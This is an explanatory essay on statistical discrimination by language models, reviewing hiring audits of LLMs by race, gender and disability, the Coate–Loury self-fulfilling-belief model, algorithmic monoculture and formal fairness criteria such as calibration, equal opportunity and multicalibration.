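Yida Chen and colleagues, whose steering method Neplenbroek and colleagues adapted, designed a dashboard to show users a chatbot's assumptions about them and let them control those assumptions. The dashboard could help the man whom Gemma treated as a woman, since steering works fairly well when the correct group is known.

In the knitting example, 44 of every 100 knitters want a detailed answer. A dashboard that showed only their age group could help the 12 who are 60 or younger, because they could correct the model's guess that they are over 60. The other 32 are over 60 and would find nothing to correct. They need to be able to tell the chatbot that they want detailed answers, and the model has to give that request more weight than their age.

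## Hiring by language models and beliefs that confirm themselves

The theory of statistical discrimination was first meant to explain how employers choose between applicants, a decision they can hand to a language model. The model may favour one group over another when their members are equally qualified. Its choices also determine who gets a chance to show what they can do, so the evidence that would correct a mistaken belief about a group may never appear.

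### Choosing between two résumés

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They invented 100 candidates for each occupation, drawing their education, experience and skills mostly from public data about the job, and turned these profiles into résumés. Each résumé had eight versions, each stating a different combination of male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not. A model read the job's requirements and the résumés of two different candidates, then had to pick one. Each model made 70,800 of these choices.

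Because the researchers knew every qualification as a number, they could estimate how much each one counted, using a logistic regression:

log(odds of choosing the first candidate) = sum of (weight × difference between the candidates)

The 20 models that had been through post-training chose women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men (a weight of 0.119), Black candidates 8 per cent more often than White ones (0.079), and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than candidates without a disability (−0.066). Given a man and a woman with the same qualifications, they would choose the woman about 53 times in 100.

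The researchers compare the advantage for women to an extra year of education, which has a weight of 0.122. A year of work experience has a weight of 0.522, so the advantage for women is worth less than three months of experience. All 20 models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. The direction of the effect for disability varied by model, and only the average was clearly negative.

In correspondence experiments, researchers send human employers fictitious applications that differ only in a trait such as race, then count the positive replies. A review of 169 such experiments found that Black applicants received 32 per cent fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones, disabled applicants 41 per cent fewer, and women 4 per cent more. On average, the models favoured Black applicants over White ones, favoured women more than these employers did, and penalised disabled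 applicants less.

The difference between the models and human employers is less certain in size than in direction. A large experiment with major US companies found a racial gap of only about 9 per cent, and another US experiment found a disability gap of 26 per cent. Human employers can call back both applicants or neither, whereas the models had to choose exactly one. The models were also given each candidate's race explicitly, while employers in such experiments usually have to infer it from a name.

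### Rewards for skill and penalties for missing experience

Two patterns in the models' choices resemble statistical discrimination. In the first, the same skills counted for more when the candidate belonged to a disadvantaged group. For a White man without a disability, one standard deviation of general skills had a weight of 0.19. The weight was higher by 0.13 for women, 0.12 for Black candidates and 0.14 for disabled candidates. A human employer might weigh skills this way if he thought that a woman had to overcome more obstacles to build the same record, and so must be more able than the record suggests. He would also do so if he thought that a résumé was a more reliable signal of ability for women than for men, and so deserved more weight.

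A larger weight on skills also means that weak skills hurt a candidate more. For candidates whose other qualifications are average, the estimates imply that women's advantage roughly disappears when their skills are one standard deviation below average. The estimates also imply that the penalty for disabled candidates grows to about 18 per cent at that skill level, while those with skills one standard deviation above average are slightly favoured. The models gave disabled candidates' skills at least as much weight as anyone else's, but each year of work experience counted slightly less for disabled candidates and slightly more for women and Black candidates.

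The second pattern appeared when a candidate had no work experience. These résumés also left out general skills, which appeared only in the descriptions of past jobs. The omission hurt everyone badly, but some groups slightly more. The models chose women 15 per cent more often than identical men when the candidates had experience, but 10 per cent more often when they had none. The penalty for disabled candidates rose from 7 to 11 per cent. Black candidates' advantage fell from 10 to 8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

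This is what we would expect from an employer who relies on low expectations of a group when he lacks information about the person. But low expectations can't be the whole explanation, because such an employer would rank a woman without experience below an otherwise identical man, and the models still preferred the woman. Something else must favour women regardless of what the résumé contains. It could be a general preference for women or a learned habit of avoiding the appearance of sexism.

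Wang, Shen and Thaler leave open whether the models' beliefs about the groups are accurate. The candidates were invented, so there is no job performance to compare with the models' choices, and the experiment didn't ask the models how well they expected each candidate to perform. These gaps matter because in Bohren and colleagues' hiring game, offers that looked like dislike of Americans came mostly from a mistaken belief about their scores. To settle the question, researchers would need a model's prediction of each person's performance and records of how real workers with those qualifications performed.

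### What post-training changed

The study includes ten comparisons between a post-trained model and its base model. The table gives the average weights as percentages, then as the years of education that would have the same effect on the model's choice.

| Group | Base models | After post-training | Base models, in years of education | After post-training, in years of education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
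| Women | +2.6% | +13% | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black candidates | +1.9% | +10% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled candidates | −3.4% | −8% | −1.6 | −0.9 |

The percentages support the researchers' main conclusion that post-training increases the effect of demographics. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the disability penalty more than doubled.

The last two columns suggest a different reading. The base models chose almost at random and barely responded to qualifications. Post-training made them respond three to five times as strongly to education, experience, grades and skills, and their response to demographics grew too. The advantages for women and Black candidates hardly changed relative to the effect of education, but grew by about half relative to the effect of grades or technical skills. The disability penalty shrank by every such measure. A base model treats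 groups nearly equally because it picks almost at random, so no employer would want to use it. The larger percentages are still the relevant ones for an applicant facing the finished model.

The researchers looked for the cause of the disability penalty in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose data are public. In the safety portion of its post-training data, examples advocating equal standing for disabled people were 34 per cent rarer than equivalent examples about gender and 40 per cent rarer than those about race. Inside the model, post-training also shifted the effect of disability on the decision less favourably than it shifted the effects of gender and race. This fits the idea that models learn to favour the groups whose equality the examples defend. Testing this idea would require retraining a model with more of these examples about disability and checking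 whether the penalty shrinks.

### Why hiring audits disagree

Other audits also find that recent models tend to favour women and Black candidates, though often by very little. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back candidates for real job postings. The candidates came in pairs that differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with typically White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

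Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The results for the later models are solid, but the older generation consists of a single model. The reversal also may not last. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear racial gap.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports the preference for women outside English too, in five models that assessed Japanese résumés for Japanese companies. The models even rated women higher on cultural fit with the Japanese workplace, which men have historically dominated. That looks more like a general rule in favour of women than a belief about how Japanese employers behave.

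The direction of a model's bias can depend on which decision it is asked to make. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. Some offered women about 89 cents for every dollar they offered men. An auditor who tested only hiring or only pay would miss that these models favoured women in one decision and men in the other.

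The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models and found that advertisements written in "agentic" language, which stresses traits like independence and ambition, lowered female candidates' scores. Communal language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed this effect. Language that subtly signalled exclusion greatly lowered non-White candidates' scores.

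Realistic detail in a hiring test can reveal a gap between groups that a simpler test misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Telling the models to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests but no longer did. Karvonen and Marks did reduce the bias by finding and neutralising the directions in a model's internal activity that represent race and gender.

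*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the most sceptical of these audits, found no reliable gap between groups. It gave five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs, credit and urgent medical care. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. When four applications differed only in the applicants' names, the models always declared a tie, and when asked openly what the task was for, they called it a test of bias 89 per cent of the time. A tie in such an obvious test reveals little about how a model treats real applicants, who are never identical.

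Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applicants' qualifications also differed. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race or gender, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones on a five-point scale. This difference was in the same direction as in the other audits, but it was not significant after the correction. In Wang, Shen and Thaler's study, the preference between equal candidates was about 52 to 48 in favour of Black candidates. A ranking test like Vohra and Ravikiran's could miss a preference that small when the applicants clearly differ in quality.

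Given these studies, a recent general-purpose model that is shown equal résumés and asked whom to interview is unlikely to favour White men by much. The gap usually runs the other way or is too small to detect. This conclusion does not extend to disability, pay or job advertisements with loaded wording. To find out what a particular system does, an employer has to test it with the questions and advertisements it will receive.

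### How an expectation comes true

Even if an audit showed that a language model's beliefs about two groups were accurate, the groups might differ only because employers expected them to. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, developed Arrow's idea into an economic model in which this happens even though employers pay everyone the same for the same job and discriminate only in deciding who gets the better job.

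In their model, workers first decide whether to train for the better job, knowing what it will cost them. An employer then sees a worker's group and a noisy test result, but not whether the worker has trained. He sets a standard for each group based on how many of its members he thinks are trained.

An invented example shows how a belief can make itself true. The better job is worth $10,000 more to a worker than the ordinary one. In both groups, A and B, the cost of training is spread evenly across workers from zero to $10,000. On the employer's test, 20 per cent of trained workers score high and 80 per cent score in the middle, while 40 per cent of untrained workers score in the middle and 60 per cent score low. The employer gains as much from a trained worker in the better job as he loses from an untrained one, so he should accept middle scorers if at least half of them are trained.

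If he thinks 60 per cent of A are trained, he will expect 75 per cent of A's middle scorers to be trained, so he will accept them. If he thinks only 20 per cent of B are trained, he will expect a third of B's middle scorers to be trained, so he will turn them away. The table shows the effect on the workers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share the employer believes is trained | 60% | 20% |
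| Chance of the better job with training | 100% | 20% |
| Chance of the better job without training | 40% | 0% |
| What training is worth to a worker | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Share who find training worth its cost | 60% | 20% |

The last row matches the first, so the employer is right about both groups. He would also be right if he expected 60 per cent of both groups to be trained, because B would then respond as A does. The groups started with the same abilities and costs, yet a trained member of A always gets the better job, while only one in five trained members of B does.

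Fixing this requires many employers to change their expectations of B at once. A single employer who treated B more generously would lose money on B's middle scorers, two-thirds of whom are untrained, and the group's members would gain little from training if every other employer still turned them away.

A law could force the change by requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate, but Coate and Loury show that this may not work. In the example, 76 per cent of A get the better job. Employers might comply by giving B the same standard as A, after which 60 per cent of B would train and the law would no longer be needed. But they could also keep a lower opinion of B and meet the requirement by promoting a third of its low scorers. An untrained member of B would then have a 60 per cent chance of the better job, so training would be worth only $4,000 and only 40 per cent would train.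 The better job would still go to 76 per cent of B, and employers would still be right that B was less well trained. With these numbers, this way of complying is cheaper for employers if B makes up less than a third of all workers.

Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested both outcomes in a laboratory. Participants readily reproduced most features of the good outcome but did not behave as the theory predicts for the bad one. The bad outcome may therefore be harder to sustain among real people than the theory suggests.

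An expectation can also come true after someone is hired. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2016), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied cashiers in French grocery stores who were scheduled to work with different managers. When minority cashiers worked under managers whom a psychological test had classed as biased, they were absent more often and scanned items more slowly. The biased managers seem to have caused these cashiers to make less effort by interacting with them less. On average, minority and majority cashiers performed equally well, so a store comparing the averages would have seen no problem. But under unbiased managers, minority cashiers performed significantly better than majority cashiers.

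Language models that screen applicants could create such incentives too, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest that they would discourage training. In the Coate–Loury model, a worker's incentive to train depends on how much a qualification improves their chances. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that skills improved the chances of women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than those of White men without a disability. If applicants from these groups knew this, they would have more reason to acquire skills. Disabled candidates benefited less from work experience, which would have a slight opposite effect on their incentives.

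### Inventing differences between equal groups

In the Coate–Loury model, a belief survives because it becomes true. A false belief can also survive if nobody tests it. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed how this can happen when a model has no prior beliefs about the groups.

They used a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city on filling jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one candidate from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks a candidate, learns whether the hire succeeded and tries to make as many successful hires as possible. Every candidate has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

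The researchers sorted the jobs into four types, according to whether people associate them with competence, warmth, both or neither. Their stratification index is 0 if each group's hires are spread evenly over the four types and 2 if each group works in only one type. A group split evenly between two types scores 1. Assigning candidates at random gave 0.25, not 0, because about ten hires per group rarely divide evenly. People scored 0.84. The 2025 frontier models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, close to complete segregation.

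Which group ended up in which jobs varied a good deal between runs, so the invented names were not the main cause of the segregation. Within each model family, newer and larger models segregated the groups more. These models also did better on a standard test of social bias, but the test consists of separate questions, so it can't detect a bias that develops over a series of decisions.

Wu, Liu and colleagues attribute the result to too little exploration. Anyone who makes repeated choices has to balance using an option that has worked against trying others to learn about them. If the first doctor is a Tufa and succeeds, as nine in ten hires do, hiring another Tufa seems sensible. So does trying a different group after a Weki fails as a lawyer. But with four groups and four types of job, a player who tried each of the 16 combinations once would see one or two fail by chance. A player who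 then avoids those combinations will never find out that they were as good as the rest.

In this game, such caution does not lower the player's expected score. Every choice has the same 90 per cent chance of success, so a fully segregated city and a fully mixed one both produce 36 successes on average. The reward therefore gives the model no reason to explore, and all the harm falls on the groups. In a real labour market, the group confined to janitors' jobs would earn less than the group that supplied the doctors.

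The researchers also tried a version in which the groups really differed, with chances of success from 75 to 90 per cent depending on the type of job. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a type of job only 26 per cent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Doubling the rounds to 80 didn't help. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because even a player who tried every pairing of group and job type equally often would have tried each only five times, too few to tell 75 from 90 per cent reliably.

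Several interventions supported the explanation. When the researchers cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, most first attempts failed, so the models had to try other options and segregated the groups less. Raising the temperature to 1.5, which made the models' choices more random, had no significant effect on three of the four models tested. Having the models reason step by step reduced segregation only a little.

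Giving the models more information about the candidates helped more. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. Relevant facts seem to give a model a way to explain why one person succeeded and another failed without relying on ethnicity. Some models still had an index around 0.7 when given both age and education.

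The most effective remedy was to reward diversity explicitly in the instructions, which led nearly all the models to spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would. General appeals to fairness worked less well. Because the instruction rewards almost exactly what the index measures, the result shows that models can follow it, but not that they became better at learning about the groups. The researchers note that enforcing diversity can lower the number of successful hires if groups do differ in their chances of success, for example because of unequal schooling.

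### When many employers use the same model

An applicant misjudged by one employer can normally try another. If ten employers each have an independent one-in-two chance of rejecting her, all ten will reject her about once in a thousand times. If all ten use the same model and it always gives her résumé the same score, that chance is one in two. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined about 4 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used screening software from one company, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. The software did not use language models, but the data show what can happen when many employers use the same system to judge applicants. On average, the software advised against 42 per cent of the applicants for a position.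 If those decisions had been independent, about 3 per cent of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected from all four, but 10 per cent were. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected every time.

One reason is that pymetrics kept each person's results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. In Phelps's model, an applicant who scores badly after a poor night's sleep does better on the next employer's test. With pymetrics, the same bad score could count against her for most of a year.

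Sharing a vendor may not explain all of the excess. Some applicants may suit few of the jobs they apply for, and independent employers would reject them repeatedly too. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an experiment on 108 large US companies, in which repeated rejections were no more common than expected by chance. But that experiment used fictitious résumés designed to be equally appealing, so it lacked the differences in quality that would make rejections cluster. A simulation gives better evidence that poor fit wasn't the whole explanation. When pymetrics ran a sample of 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them.

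The average across positions also hid larger disparities in some of them. Overall, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White ones, a ratio of 0.90. In about one in ten positions, however, it recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, and the difference was statistically significant. Those positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants.

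Using different language models may not make employers' decisions much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The researchers then had 20 models score real résumés and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen at random, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none, though some of those applicants were probably poor candidates.

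Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that this objection misunderstands how hiring works. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking, though sharing one changes which ten. An applicant who comes second at one firm can be first at the next, once the winner has taken a job. Kim and colleagues found some benefits of a shared model when they limited each simulated firm to one hire. The applicants who received offers got jobs they liked better, and those who could send only a few applications were at less of a disadvantage. But the applicants whom human raters thought best were less likely to be hired.

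The argument is sound about the total number of jobless people, but it also matters who they are. If employers have different biases, a disabled applicant can eventually find one who doesn't hold her disability against her, but she can't if they all use the same model and it is biased against disabled people. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared model is not always worse for a group, because no group ends up entirely at the bottom unless the model's bias is extreme, and that its biases may be easier to find and correct. Both points are reasonable, but the second helps only if someone audits the model and has the power to change it.

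Hedden and Raghavan do accept that a shared model explores too little. When many employers judge independently, a few will hire people whom others overlook, and the results will show whether the others were wrong. If every employer in the hiring game used the model that had stopped considering Weki lawyers, none would produce that evidence. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many different algorithms into one shared system, though they doubt that this is practical.

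A widely shared model could also raise the value of training for all of B, which no single employer in the Coate–Loury example can do. If the model screened applicants for every employer and began to accept B's middle scorers, training would at once be worth $6,000 to B's members instead of $2,000. Employers would lose money until those workers had time to respond. After that, 60 per cent of B would train, and employers would no longer lose money by accepting middle scorers.

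## Fairness measures that a group-average predictor can pass

Computer scientists have proposed many statistical criteria for judging whether a model's decisions about people are fair, and most of them compare groups. A model that ignores every difference among a group's members can easily pass some of these criteria, and with certain decision cut-offs it can pass several at once.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a bank for loans. In A, 80 would repay, and in B, 60 would. The bank's model scores each applicant at their group's repayment rate, which is 80 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. The bank earns $300 when a borrower repays and loses $700 when one defaults, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 70 per cent and uses that as its cut-off. It accepts all of A and rejects all of B, including the 60 people who would have repaid.

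### Three ways to compare groups

Calibration within groups requires scores to match each group's actual repayment rate. The bank's model passes because 80 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B repay, exactly as predicted.

Calibration is a weak guarantee. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that wants to avoid Black customers and scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to reject creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. This resembles redlining, a historical lending practice in the United States that is now illegal. Ignoring information can also protect a favoured group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a biased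 official who detains defendants whose risk of reoffending is above 30 per cent. He sorts Black defendants into risk levels of 10, 20 and 40 per cent but gives all white defendants the same score, which is below the threshold, so the high-risk white defendants go free.

Demographic parity requires the bank to accept the same share of each group. The bank accepts everyone in A and no one in B, so it fails by the largest possible margin.

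*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes equal opportunity, which requires the bank to accept the same share of the people who would repay in each group. The bank accepts all 80 such people in A and none of the 60 in B, so it fails this measure too.

With a cut-off of 50 per cent, however, the bank would accept everyone and pass all three tests, although its model would use no more information about any applicant than before. With a cut-off of 90 per cent, it would reject everyone and also pass. The choice of cut-off can affect the results of real audits too. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants got a 5 more often than White applicants did, but White applicants more often got at least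 a 4. The estimates were imprecise, but an auditor who checked only one cut-off could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

A group-average model satisfies demographic parity exactly when it satisfies equal opportunity. The model doesn't distinguish B's repayers from B's defaulters, so it accepts both at the same rate. A lottery that accepted half of each group would pass both tests.

Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a reason to learn more about applicants. The average loan earns the bank $100 in A and loses it $100 in B. If the bank had to accept equal shares of both groups' repayers and knew only the group rates, its profit would be zero. If it could identify all of B's repayers, it would make $28,000, with $10,000 from A and $18,000 from B. Without the rule, the same knowledge would raise its profit from $10,000 to $28,000, so the rule increases the reward for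 learning about B from $18,000 to $28,000. But the bank could also comply without learning anything, by lending to everyone, and 40 people in B would default. Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, recount an argument that such defaults can leave a group in debt and less creditworthy than before.

### Why the criteria conflict

In 2016, journalists reported that COMPAS, a program used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) showed that both claims could be true.

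They considered scores instead of decisions. In the lending example, their conditions are that the scores are calibrated within groups, that repayers have the same average score in A and B, and that defaulters do too. Write *x* for the repayers' average score and *y* for the defaulters'. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its repayment rate, so

0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.8

0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.6

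Subtracting one equation from the other gives *x* − *y* = 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0. Only a perfect predictor can meet all three conditions, unless the groups have equal repayment rates. If the rates are equal, a model can meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "not a particularly informative risk assignment".

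Even a perfect predictor would fail demographic parity, because it would accept 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B. A bank's decisions can still pass all three tests at a convenient cut-off without contradicting the theorem, as the example with 50 per cent shows.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that calibration is compatible with equalising one kind of error, but that no method of doing this is better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions. For example, a bank whose predictions were more accurate for one group could give a random share of that group's members the group average instead of their own scores. The scores would stay calibrated, and the groups' error rates would become more equal because the bank had discarded information.

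Unequal scores for people with the same outcome do not always indicate discrimination. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine a forecaster who predicts an 80 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20 per cent chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that her sunny days were as sunny as the other city's but were forecast a much higher chance of rain. The forecaster did nothing wrong, because nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny.

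The bank can use this defence only if nobody could have identified B's repayers in advance. If they had steady jobs and no missed payments, and the bank never checked, the comparison with the weather fails. Calibration and equal opportunity can't show whether anyone could have identified them, because these measures use only people's groups, scores or decisions, and outcomes.

### Treating similar people similarly

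Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a criterion that compares individuals. It requires a measure *d* of how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are as different as possible. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition is

difference in two people's chances of acceptance ≤ *d*

Suppose a woman in A and a woman in B have the same income, debts and payment history, and the measure puts them 0.05 apart. Individual fairness then allows their chances of getting a loan to differ by at most 5 percentage points. The bank is certain to accept one and reject the other, a difference of 100 percentage points, so it violates individual fairness.

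Two members of B, one who has never missed a payment and one who has defaulted on three loans, may be 0.9 apart, but the condition sets only a maximum difference in treatment, so the bank may reject both. As Dwork and colleagues note, even giving all applicants the same score satisfies the condition. In their framework, the decision-maker distinguishes between people to serve its own interests, and the fairness condition limits how differently it may treat them. The bank has an interest in finding B's good borrowers, but it can't do so without information about them.

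The result also depends heavily on who defines similarity. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could do it, and that the measure should be public and open to revision. They acknowledge that finding a suitable measure is one of the hardest parts of their approach. Combining individual fairness with demographic parity can push a lender towards treating everyone alike. If most of group B has weak credit and most of group A has strong credit, parity requires the bank to treat the two groups similarly on average, while individual fairness requires it to treat weak applicants in A like weak applicants in B. The bank then has little room to treat strong and weak applicants differently.

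### How well predictions tell people apart

Suppose the bank obtains records that divide B's applicants into 50 people with a repayment rate of 90 per cent and 50 with a rate of 30 per cent. B's average repayment rate is still 60 per cent, and the new scores are calibrated too. The table shows what happens to B. The bank accepts everyone in A in every case.

| Information about B | Cut-off | Repayers accepted | Defaulters accepted |
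|---|---|---|---|
| Group rate | 70% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| Group rate | 50% | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 |
| Individual records | 50% or 70% | 45 of 60 | 5 of 40 |

At a cut-off of 70 per cent, 45 creditworthy people get loans because the bank uses the records. At 50 per cent, using the records makes the bank reject 15 creditworthy people it would otherwise have accepted, and it now fails demographic parity and equal opportunity, both of which it passed without the records. Better information therefore doesn't help everyone or improve every fairness measure. But Garg and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of acceptances, adding information to calibrated scores never reduces the share of repayers accepted or increases the share of defaulters accepted. If the bank had to accept 50 people from B, a lottery would select about 30 repayers and 20 defaulters, while using the records would select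 45 repayers and 5 defaulters.

The Brier score measures this kind of improvement. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, with 1 for repayment and 0 for default, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes. At the bank, 70 per cent of applicants repay, so uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution measures how far repayment rates at each score differ from the overall rate. The group-average model's two rates, 80 and 60 per cent, each differ from the overall rate by 0.1, so its resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.20, barely better than the 0.21 from giving every applicant a score of 70 per cent. Adding B's records raises resolution to 0.055 and lowers the Brier score to 0.155.

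An auditor should also calculate resolution separately within each group. The group-average model's resolution within a group is always zero, because it gives everyone in the group the same score. With the records, resolution within B is 0.3² = 0.09, out of a maximum of 0.24 for perfect predictions.

Zero resolution doesn't prove that the bank was careless, because every applicant in B might have had a 60 per cent chance of repaying. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) defines a quantity called grouping loss, which distinguishes this case from one where the applicants' chances differed. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among people given the same prediction. It would be zero if everyone in B had a 60 per cent chance, but 0.09 if half had a 90 per cent chance and half had a 30 per cent chance.

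Nobody can observe the true probabilities, but an auditor can divide people with the same score by other recorded facts and compare how often each subgroup repays. This gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because unrecorded facts might reveal more differences. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in existing vision and language models, especially on data unlike the models' training data.

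The AUC, another measure of how well scores distinguish people, is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half. The bank's original model has an AUC of 0.62 overall but exactly 0.5 within each group, which is no better than chance. Corbett-Davies and Goel show how lowering the AUC can improve a model's result on a fairness measure. They took risk scores for defendants in a Florida county and set a cut-off of 25 per cent for detention. Among people who would not reoffend, more Black defendants than white ones were above the cut-off. The researchers then pooled low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave them their average score. The two groups' error rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57. By then, the Black defendants still above the cut-off were there because of bad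 luck rather than higher risk.

Language models can have the opposite fault. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) reports that the models' scores often separated people well but were badly calibrated. It also reports that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, generally improved the AUC but worsened calibration. An auditor therefore needs to check both properties.

### What multicalibration adds

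Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration to protect a group's qualified members. It requires predictions to be calibrated for every group on a long list. The groups can overlap, and the list might include every group an auditor can define by combining up to four facts on the application form.

If the form records jobs and missed payments, one such group is the members of B with a steady job and no missed payments. If 90 per cent of them repay, a score of 60 per cent is 30 points too low and the bank's model fails. To correct a model, an algorithm searches the list for a group whose members with similar scores repay more or less often than predicted. It adjusts those scores and repeats the search until no large errors remain. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this procedure can correct any predictor without making it less accurate, whereas equalising error rates can make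 predictions worse.

Each group must be large enough for the bank to estimate its repayment rate, and the bank must be able to identify its members in advance, so the list can't include "everyone in B who will repay." Protecting every possible subgroup would require perfect predictions.

Multicalibration also can't make up for missing data. If the form records only whether an applicant belongs to A or B, the only groups to check are A, B and everyone, and the group-average model passes. A longer demographic profile replaces the two averages with averages for many smaller groups. A model that gives every 62-year-old rural woman with secondary education the true average for such women can be multicalibrated for all the groups in the profile and still not distinguish between any two of these women.

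### Applying the criteria to generated text

An auditor can apply all these measures to a chatbot that approves loans, because it makes decisions and its applicants later repay or default. But a chatbot that writes stories or gives advice may not produce a score or an answer that can later be proved wrong. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) examines thirteen formal fairness conditions and finds that none determines what mix of people a model should depict when the prompt doesn't specify their demographics. Different conditions require a person whose group is known, a decision, a score or a true outcome, and a fictional character such as a doctor in a story has no true outcome.

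*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that no general-purpose language model can be fair in every use. For example, gender should usually not affect a loan decision but can matter in medical advice. Individual fairness would need a different measure of similarity for each task. These are good reasons not to certify a model as fair in general, but an auditor can still test it for one purpose, as the paper recommends.

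Some criteria have versions for generated material. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, studied programs that sharpen blurred pictures. They propose that among the sharp pictures made from a given blurred one, each group should be as common as it is among the originals that could have produced it. Drawing at random from the correct distribution achieves this, but always choosing the most likely picture does not. In one test, where 80 per cent of the training pictures showed dogs and the rest cats, a program called PULSE turned 80 per cent of the cats into dogs and only 2 per cent of the dogs into cats.

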